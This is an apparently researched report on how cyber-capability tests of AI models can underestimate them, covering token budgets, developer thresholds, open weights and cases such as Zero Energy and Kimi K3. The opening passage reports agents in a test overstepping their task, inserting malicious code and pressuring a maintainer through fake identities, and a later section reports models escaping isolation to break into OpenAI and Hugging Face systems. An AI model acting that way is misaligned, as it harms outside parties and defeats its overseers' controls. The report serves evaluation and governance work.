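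In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm outside the test, although AISI acknowledged that in several cases the agents came close to succeeding.

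AISI chose some of the conditions to bring the test closer to the models' ceiling. It disabled the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a capable attacker would. The difficulty of the task may also have contributed to agents going outside it. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more transgressive solutions, and a test of the ceiling needs very hard tasks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents sometimes went outside the task even with the right instructions.

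During the incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind, so a tester could not treat their attempts as independent when calculating pass@k.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing now that it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring that could flag or block actions during a run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments.

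The new controls may lower scores, because an agent with restricted access may be unable to look up documentation, search for published exploits or download new tools, as a real attacker can. AISI aims to keep the ranges realistic by using fine-grained controls instead of removing access. A tester could also put copies of common tools and documents inside the simulated network, but would have to guess what the agent might need.

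However, open internet access can also make a score too high. The International Network recommends disabling access where it isn't essential, because models may search online for a benchmark's answers. A lower score after AISI's changes could mean that the agents had lost a legitimate tool or a way to cheat. To find out which, testers could run harmless tasks whose answers are unpublished, with and without access, and read the transcripts to see how the agents used it.

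## What does a low estimate do to a release decision?

A test result affects a release mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer plans to add safeguards. A model judged to be below a threshold is released with lighter safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, a model that reaches none of the thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". If a test underestimates a dangerous model and the developer wrongly judges it to be below a threshold, the public gets the model without the safeguards that the developer thought necessary.

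OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyber attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model with tools is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

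These thresholds require both finding flaws and exploiting them, so a test of finding alone could show that a model is close to a threshold, but not that it has crossed one.

### One threshold and two decisions

The token budget used in a test can determine whether a developer restricts a model. AISI's hypothetical model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose a developer restricts access to any model that scores at least 20%. It would approve this model for general release after a test with 2 million tokens, but restrict it after a test with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, the score reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens, so a test with any smaller budget would lead to general release.

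The number of attempts can reverse the decision too. With 2 million tokens, five attempts per task could raise the model's score from 5% to as much as 23%. If a rule sets a 20% threshold but doesn't specify the token budget and the number of attempts, it leaves the decision to whoever designs the test.

A modest safety margin would not help here. With a margin of 10 points, the developer would restrict any model that scored at least 10%, but this model scored 5% and would still pass. The margin would have to be at least 15 points for the developer to restrict it.

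A success rate may also be the wrong quantity for a threshold. Suppose short attempts cost $0.40 each and long ones cost $10. A success then costs $8 with short attempts and about $33 with long ones. An attacker who can search offline would choose the short attempts, even though their 5% success rate looks reassuring to evaluators. A threshold based on cost per success could flag the model at either budget.

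### What developers' policies require

OpenAI's framework commits the company to tests that "measure the full extent of model capabilities". If a model may be underperforming on purpose, the testers should find an elicitation method that overcomes this or "use a conservative upper bound" on its results. The thresholds are descriptions rather than scores, so someone has to judge which test results show that a model can attack "reasonably hardened targets". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

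OpenAI has also adopted an informal safety margin. It said in a post on cyber resilience that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'". An underestimate near the High threshold does less damage under this policy because the preparations no longer depend on the score. The policy gives no similar protection at the Critical threshold.

Google's framework is more specific about test conditions. Its testers "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so the results cover the systems people are likely to build with the model. Google also acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its testers do, and concludes that tests should be conservative. But a tester could defend either 2 million or 50 million tokens as "appropriate".

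Google uses alert thresholds as a safety margin, to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google examines the model more closely. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold. The framework doesn't fix the size of the margin, and Google states that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

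Google has only one critical level for cyber, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026, Google added a lower level with proportionate safeguards for some other dangers, such as biological weapons, but not for cyber. More therefore depends on correctly judging whether a model has reached the single cyber level.

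The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In October 2024, the company replaced these numerical rules with general requirements to match the effort expected of potential attackers and to estimate informally how much further research would raise the scores. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods go out of date, and the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to support a precise buffer.

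The numerical rules had not guaranteed good elicitation either. In a review of its first year under them, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some tests had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or prompting it to reason before answering. One set of tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial underelicitation was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

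Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, sets no rule for elicitation and no threshold for cyber ability. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish a risk report every three to six months. The policy requires outside review only in some cases, such as when a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research.

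The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

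The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most detailed elicitation requirements of the four. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include more computing at test time, better scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning. What counts as state of the art will keep changing, but the elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and the conditions in which signatories expect people to use the model. Signatories must also set a safety margin that allows for underelicitation, among other uncertainties. Each company chooses the size of its margin, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office.

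Signing the code is voluntary, but it lets a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

### The US deadline of 1 August 2026

A government can also test models under conditions that the developer doesn't choose. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Such a process could give officials an estimate based on more demanding tests than a company's own, but outsiders couldn't check the budgets and scaffolds used.

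Any new standard would also need harder tasks. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. When a model solves every task, its score shows only a minimum level of skill. Testers can't conclude from that score that the model is below a higher threshold, however carefully they chose the budget.

### Acting on what a test cannot rule out

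OpenAI faced this kind of uncertainty in August 2026 with its unreleased model Astra. Based on test results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so.

The two announcements correspond to two rules for handling uncertainty. Under the first, a developer adds safeguards only once it has shown that a model is above a threshold, so every weakness in the test makes a release with lighter safeguards more likely. Under the second, the developer adds safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, so a weak test leads to more caution. OpenAI applied the second rule to Astra about three and a half weeks before it had the evidence that the first would have required.

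OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for all work with Astra and monitoring whenever the model used tools. Many training and testing jobs stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. These precautions were expensive, so a developer that tests its own models has a financial reason to accept a low score, though OpenAI did not act on it here.

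The slowdown was OpenAI's response to both Astra and an incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that models running with reduced safeguards in an internal cyber test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

The incident involved a different unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Since Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, the other model caused harm without that rating. A threshold that takes effect only at release comes too late to prevent this kind of accident. An underestimate during development can also leave the test environment too weakly protected. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework.

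### Why open weights raise the stakes

A developer that finds it has underestimated a closed model can tighten the filters, limit who has access or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once it has published the weights, because other people have copies and can remove the safeguards.

After a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep improving its results. Kang and colleagues raised the score of the open-weight model MiMo on part of ExploitBench from 32.4% to 67.0% by changing only the scaffold. A developer that had relied on the lower score when deciding to release the weights could not have reversed that decision.

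Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could add with very little computing. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, they started with an agent built on an open-weight model and allowed themselves 8 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost $24. They tried five kinds of improvement:

- repeating the attempts
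- allowing more turns in each attempt
- having the model revise its own prompt
- having it revise the agent's workflow
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts

Within this budget, the researchers improved the agent's performance on InterCode-CTF by more than 40% without help from a stronger model or human experts. This is a relative improvement, so a 40% gain would, for example, raise a score from 50% to 70%. The tasks are easy capture-the-flag exercises, so the result is weak evidence about finding unknown flaws in real software, but it shows that a developer's test can be out of date almost as soon as the weights are public.

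Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that change after a failed attempt. Repeated attempts help much less against targets that change, so how much they help depends on the attack as well as the budget.

The safety margin for an open-weight model has to cover future improvements in elicitation methods. If a model scores 15%, the threshold is 20% and better methods add 10 points a year, the model will reach the threshold in six months. The developer of a closed model can retest it and add safeguards at that point, but the developer of an open-weight model has to allow for the increase before release.

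Publishing weights also helps defenders, who can then search private code without sending it to another company and do security work without anyone's permission. Google's framework allows the company to publish a model above a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google also considers whether other public models are already as capable and have weaker safeguards, since releasing another equally capable model would then add little risk. But if Google overestimated those other models, it would underestimate the risk of its own release.

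### Weighing the two errors

Let *q* be the probability that a model is above the threshold. If it is, releasing it with light safeguards causes harm *H*. If it isn't, restricting it wastes a benefit *D*. Restriction then has the lower expected cost when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*D*, or

*q* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

Suppose restricting a harmless model would waste 10 units of benefit, and releasing a dangerous one would cause 5 units of harm a month. If the model is closed and the developer corrects the mistake after two months, the total harm *H* is 10, and the developer should restrict the model only if *q* is above 50%. If the weights are open and the harm continues for 20 months, *H* is 100 and the cutoff falls to about 9%.

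In an earlier example, there was still a 17% chance after a thorough search for better elicitation that the true score was at least 20 points higher. If a gap of that size would put the model above the threshold, that risk would be low enough to release the closed model but too high to publish the weights.

Nobody can measure *H* and *D* this precisely, but there is some evidence on each. The harm from a low estimate depends on how quickly attackers act and how slowly defenders repair their systems. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, cites data in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. If the data group flaws by date of disclosure, the decline may look steeper than it was, because flaws disclosed in 2026 have not yet had time to be exploited late.

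Many organizations install fixes much more slowly. IAPS also cites a 2024 survey of organizations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed security fixes at least once a month. An attacker with a capable model could work out the flaw from a published fix and have weeks to exploit it.

OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. If a developer underestimates a model and releases it to everyone at once, defenders lose the chance to use it first.

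A high estimate also harms defenders by keeping a useful tool from them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, and that the company is still trying to reduce how many legitimate coding requests they block. A programmer who can't get a model to check a login function may release it with a flaw.

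Repeated high estimates can also make later warnings less credible. If a developer withholds a model as too dangerous, similar models become public a few months later, and no disaster follows, many people will take the next warning less seriously. They may do so even if the first warning was correct and the delay gave defenders time to prevent the harm, because outsiders can't easily tell a successful precaution from an unnecessary one.

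### Mythos Preview's restricted release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to members of Project Glasswing, which included large technology companies and more than 40 other organizations, rather than releasing it to the public. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have required this restriction. The company imposed it because it judged the model's abilities to be unusually dangerous.

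Part of the evidence behind the release decision depended on the test budget, since Mythos Preview could not have completed The Last Ones under a cap of 10 million tokens. Such a cap would not necessarily have led to a public release, because the model also did well on long capture-the-flag tasks with a small budget and was far better than its predecessor at writing exploits.

The restriction gave Glasswing members a temporary head start. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and adversaries could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. By July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack once.

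Defenders used much of the head start to find flaws and made less progress in fixing them. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A longer restriction would not have fixed this by itself, because there were too few people to check and repair flaws. But a public release in April would have given attackers the same tool while nearly all of those flaws were still unpatched.

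Some defenders had to wait for help. IAPS noted that Glasswing appeared to leave out the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose products run power grids and factories. It also questioned how much of the support would reach open-source maintainers. Anthropic had offered usage credits, mostly to large companies, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Six months later, the company started a program for critical infrastructure and launched OSS-Scanner, which is free for open-source projects.

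Nobody can observe what attackers would have done with unrestricted access, so the case doesn't prove that the high estimate prevented harm. The evidence for restricting the model is stronger for exploitation than for discovery, where the model's advantage on a fixed budget was unclear.

Anthropic has since relied less on withholding whole models. Since October 2026, security professionals who pass its checks can apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1 and have fewer restrictions on cyber work. A high estimate therefore does less harm to defenders who qualify. A volunteer maintainer who doesn't qualify still has to depend on a service such as OSS-Scanner.

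## Have public claims of low risk held up?

Developers often publish a risk judgment when they release a model, so readers can later compare it with new evidence. Several judgments from 2024 and 2025 now look mistaken because models have become so much better at finding and exploiting flaws. But later evidence can seem to contradict an old claim for three different reasons:

- The model was stronger than the test measured, which is underelicitation.
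- A later model was stronger, and the claim was correct for the model it described.
- The claim went beyond its test, for example by drawing conclusions about real attacks from small exercises.

Retesting an old model can show whether higher scores come from better testing or better models. If the old model does much better on the same tasks with better tools or a larger budget, the original test understated its skill. If it still fails where a newer model succeeds under the same conditions, the models themselves differ. Project Naptime retested GPT-4 Turbo in this way and showed that the model's near-zero buffer overflow scores were far too low.

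### Llama 3 in July 2024

Meta published CyberSecEval 3 on 23 July 2024 to accompany its Llama 3 models. The paper, by Wan and colleagues, rated the risk of someone using these models for autonomous attacks on computer networks as "low given its very limited assessed capabilities". It based this rating on 85 runs of a simulated ransomware attack. The models could run commands on a machine with standard hacking tools to attack a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. They found open services and sometimes identified a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed.

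This many failures is strong evidence about that set-up. If the chance of success had been above about 3.5% per run, there would have been at least a 95% chance of one or more successes in 85 runs. However, Wan and colleagues did not try advanced prompting, such as having the model plan before acting, and their description of the test does not include a limit on tokens or turns. They acknowledged that attackers might do better with more work on prompts, fine-tuning or a scaffold. Anyone could make these improvements, because Meta published the models' weights.

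The claim was therefore a fair summary of the 85 runs, but the runs were not enough to support it as a judgment of what attackers could do with the models. It is less clear whether the test also underestimated the models. Finding out would require running Llama 3 405B itself on the same server with a better scaffold, since successful attacks by newer open-weight models are not evidence of what it could do.

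Meta also tested whether Llama 3 405B helped people carry out attacks. It recruited 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security, and gave each an hour on one hacking challenge without the model and an hour on a similar one with it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the release, participants had internet access in both hours, so the study measured what the model added to web search.

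The novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Wan and colleagues called the benefit negligible. But they acknowledged that results varied so much between participants that the study could detect only large effects. It therefore could not rule out a benefit of around 22% for novices. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice may have exaggerated the model's apparent benefit, while time pressure in the second hour may have hidden some of it.

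Wan and colleagues' broader claim, that current models could not use feedback from analysis tools to find flaws in real programs, also went beyond what they had tested. Before the end of 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent used such feedback to find a flaw in SQLite. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Project Zero had already tested by June, although Google may have updated the model in between. Wan and colleagues' view that no evidence showed AI outperforming conventional tools on real software held up better, because the Big Sleep team did not think its agent would beat a fuzzer built for the target program.

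### OpenAI's ratings of GPT-4o and gpt-oss

In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI rated the model "low risk" for cybersecurity. The test consisted of 172 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 1% of the professional ones.

In the failed attempts OpenAI describes, GPT-4o often started with a reasonable strategy but didn't change course when the strategy failed, or it missed an essential insight. Those look like limits of the model. In other attempts, it printed large files that filled its context window, which a scaffold that shortened long outputs could have prevented. The score was therefore probably somewhat too low, but the card doesn't report how many attempts failed this way.

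AISI later tested GPT-4o on its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With 10 million tokens, the model completed an average of 1.7 steps, compared with 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a year and a half later. That budget was much larger than OpenAI's 30 rounds of tool use, which would total only about 0.9 million tokens if each round added 2,000 tokens and the model reread all earlier rounds. AISI also found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, which would take GPT-4o from 1.7 steps to 2.7.

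AISI's test gave GPT-4o more opportunity to show its ability, and the model still made little progress. The test was not a full retest, because attacking a network is a different task from a capture-the-flag exercise. The best explanation for the difference between GPT-4o's rating and today's concerns is that later models were stronger. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber ability and could not rule out Critical for Astra, but neither judgment shows that GPT-4o's rating was wrong.

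A low score isn't enough to establish low risk, however. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment must also consider whether attackers would adopt a model and how much harm they could do with it. In their case study, models used as security assistants complied with most requests and gave moderately accurate answers, but they judged the risk from this use to be only moderate because it gave attackers little practical advantage. The same reasoning can raise a risk estimate, since a model that solves few tasks may be dangerous if many attackers use it on poorly defended targets.

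In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The release implied that OpenAI rated both models below High, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards that OpenAI requires for a model rated High.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI made 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag task and reported pass@12. It also tested a version called cybermax, but left its results on the college tasks out of the comparison because its training data had included those tasks. OpenAI no longer reported results on the high-school tasks, which it considered too easy to reveal anything about risk. GPT-4o had solved only 19% of tasks at that level. The number of attempts counted in the reported score had risen only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement since GPT-4o probably came from better models and scaffolds.

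Published weights make a later retest easier, since the model cannot change or disappear. In 2026, for example, the developer clearbluejar ran gpt-oss-20b in AISLE's scanner, where it detected a real flaw in FreeBSD. OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks had not measured this skill. But detecting one flaw in a limited set of files is far from automating the discovery and exploitation of important vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't contradict a rating below High.

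### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published a surprising result from its Zero Energy range, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

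| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Since that was the best of 12 successes, the median of $168 is a better guide to what an attack on this network would cost. Some news reports contrasted the five hours with AISI's five months of work, but Thesis9 points out that AISI spent those months building the test.

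Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated security controls but no people watching for an intruder, so it did not test whether the models could avoid detection. A misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold.

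The attack was also harder because the models had no internet access and the network had no cloud systems or real users, which would have offered more ways to break in. AISI describes the result as a lower bound.

Zero Energy is mainly a case of a failed forecast about new models, because AISI expected it to be longer before a model solved the range. It isn't a case of underelicitation, which would mean that AISI had tested the two Astra models earlier and scored them too low. The range was new, AISI had not claimed that these models were weak, and OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical in September. Even the failure of the forecast is less clear than it looks, because the foothold made the range easier than AISI had intended. The foothold presumably helped all three models, so it can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

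Underelicitation may still have contributed to the forecast. AISI's results show that a small token budget makes the trend in cyber ability look slower than it is, so a forecast based on such tests would underestimate progress. De Zoete's statement doesn't describe how AISI made its forecast, so this is a guess.

An attack with many steps can also go from impossible to routine suddenly. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps in a row and the agent can't retry any of them. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time completes about 4% of its attacks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes 82%. Real agents can retry, so the change is usually less abrupt. But a tester who counts only completed attacks may still see almost no progress until shortly before a model solves the range.

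Separate tests suggest that something like this happened. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success on individual challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85%. On simulated network attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%. These gaps are much smaller than the gap on Zero Energy, where one model solved every completed run and the other solved none.

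GPT-5.6 Sol's zero could be an underestimate, since AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The zero also doesn't show that the model is poor at finding flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes several previously unknown vulnerabilities that the model found in real targets, including widely used software and mobile devices. OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical, which is consistent with both results because Critical requires success against hardened targets.

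GPT-6 Astra's record is harder to interpret. Irregular concluded that the abilities it had observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". About three months later, AISI reported that the same model had succeeded 11 times on Zero Energy, which it considered a successful attack on a hardened target. Irregular may have underestimated the model, but the targets differed and AISI's runs began with a foothold. Only a rerun on Irregular's targets could settle the question. The later result doesn't make Irregular's conclusion false, because that conclusion covered only what Irregular had observed. The evidence didn't support the broader claim that GPT-6 Astra cannot attack hardened targets.

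### The assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to become public. In the version NIST published on 23 July 2026, they concluded that the model performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" on their preliminary tests. They limited the claim to that comparison and those tests, and did not conclude from it that the model was safe.

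ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw to exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code on any of the 41 bugs, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. The institutes warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability was less certain than for other models because it came from this one benchmark. They had run only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

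The institutes were equally specific about The Last Ones, the simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, while the two most reliable closed models had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also listed ways the simulation was easier to attack than a real network, such as its lack of defenders and its planted entry point.

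They also said they had tested the American models with safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from each.

The assessment reports one success in ten attempts but doesn't mention that this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It also doesn't name the scaffold or the turn limit for ExploitBench, which could matter a great deal. Kang and colleagues found that the open-weight model MiMo went from exploiting none of 21 bugs to exploiting five when a different scaffold kept it working. Kimi K3's score of zero might rise in the same way. AISI planned to run its standard tests on the model once the weights were public, when outside researchers could also test it.

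### How to word a bounded claim

A bounded claim states what a model did under specified conditions. It uses "did not" rather than "cannot", and gives the number of attempts and the budget alongside the result. Wan and colleagues disclosed most of the limits of their tests, but a reader who saw only the word "low" would have missed them. A bounded claim should also mention the untested change most likely to alter the result. The table compares three simplified broad claims with wording that the evidence supports.

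| Broad claim | Bounded claim |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 poses a low risk of autonomous attacks. | In 85 runs with simple prompts, Llama 3 models never exploited a Windows server with known vulnerabilities. We did not test fine-tuning or better scaffolds, which anyone can add once the weights are public. |
| GPT-4o poses a low cyber risk. | With ten attempts per task and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, GPT-4o solved 1% of our professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. We did not measure how well it finds unknown flaws in real software. |
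| GPT-5.6 Sol cannot break into a well-secured network. | GPT-5.6 Sol solved Zero Energy in none of our runs, with safeguards disabled and some initial access to internal systems. More time, more tokens or different prompts might change this. |

If a developer also claims that the risk is low, it should do so in a separate sentence that explains who might use the model, what they could already do without it and how much harm could follow. Readers can then accept the test result and still dispute the claim about risk.

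Forecasts also need to be stated separately, with a date, a probability and the test conditions. AISI might have written, "We think there is an 80% chance that no model released before June 2027 will solve this range from outside the network with 100 million tokens per attempt." The November runs would not have settled that forecast, because the models started with a foothold inside the network.
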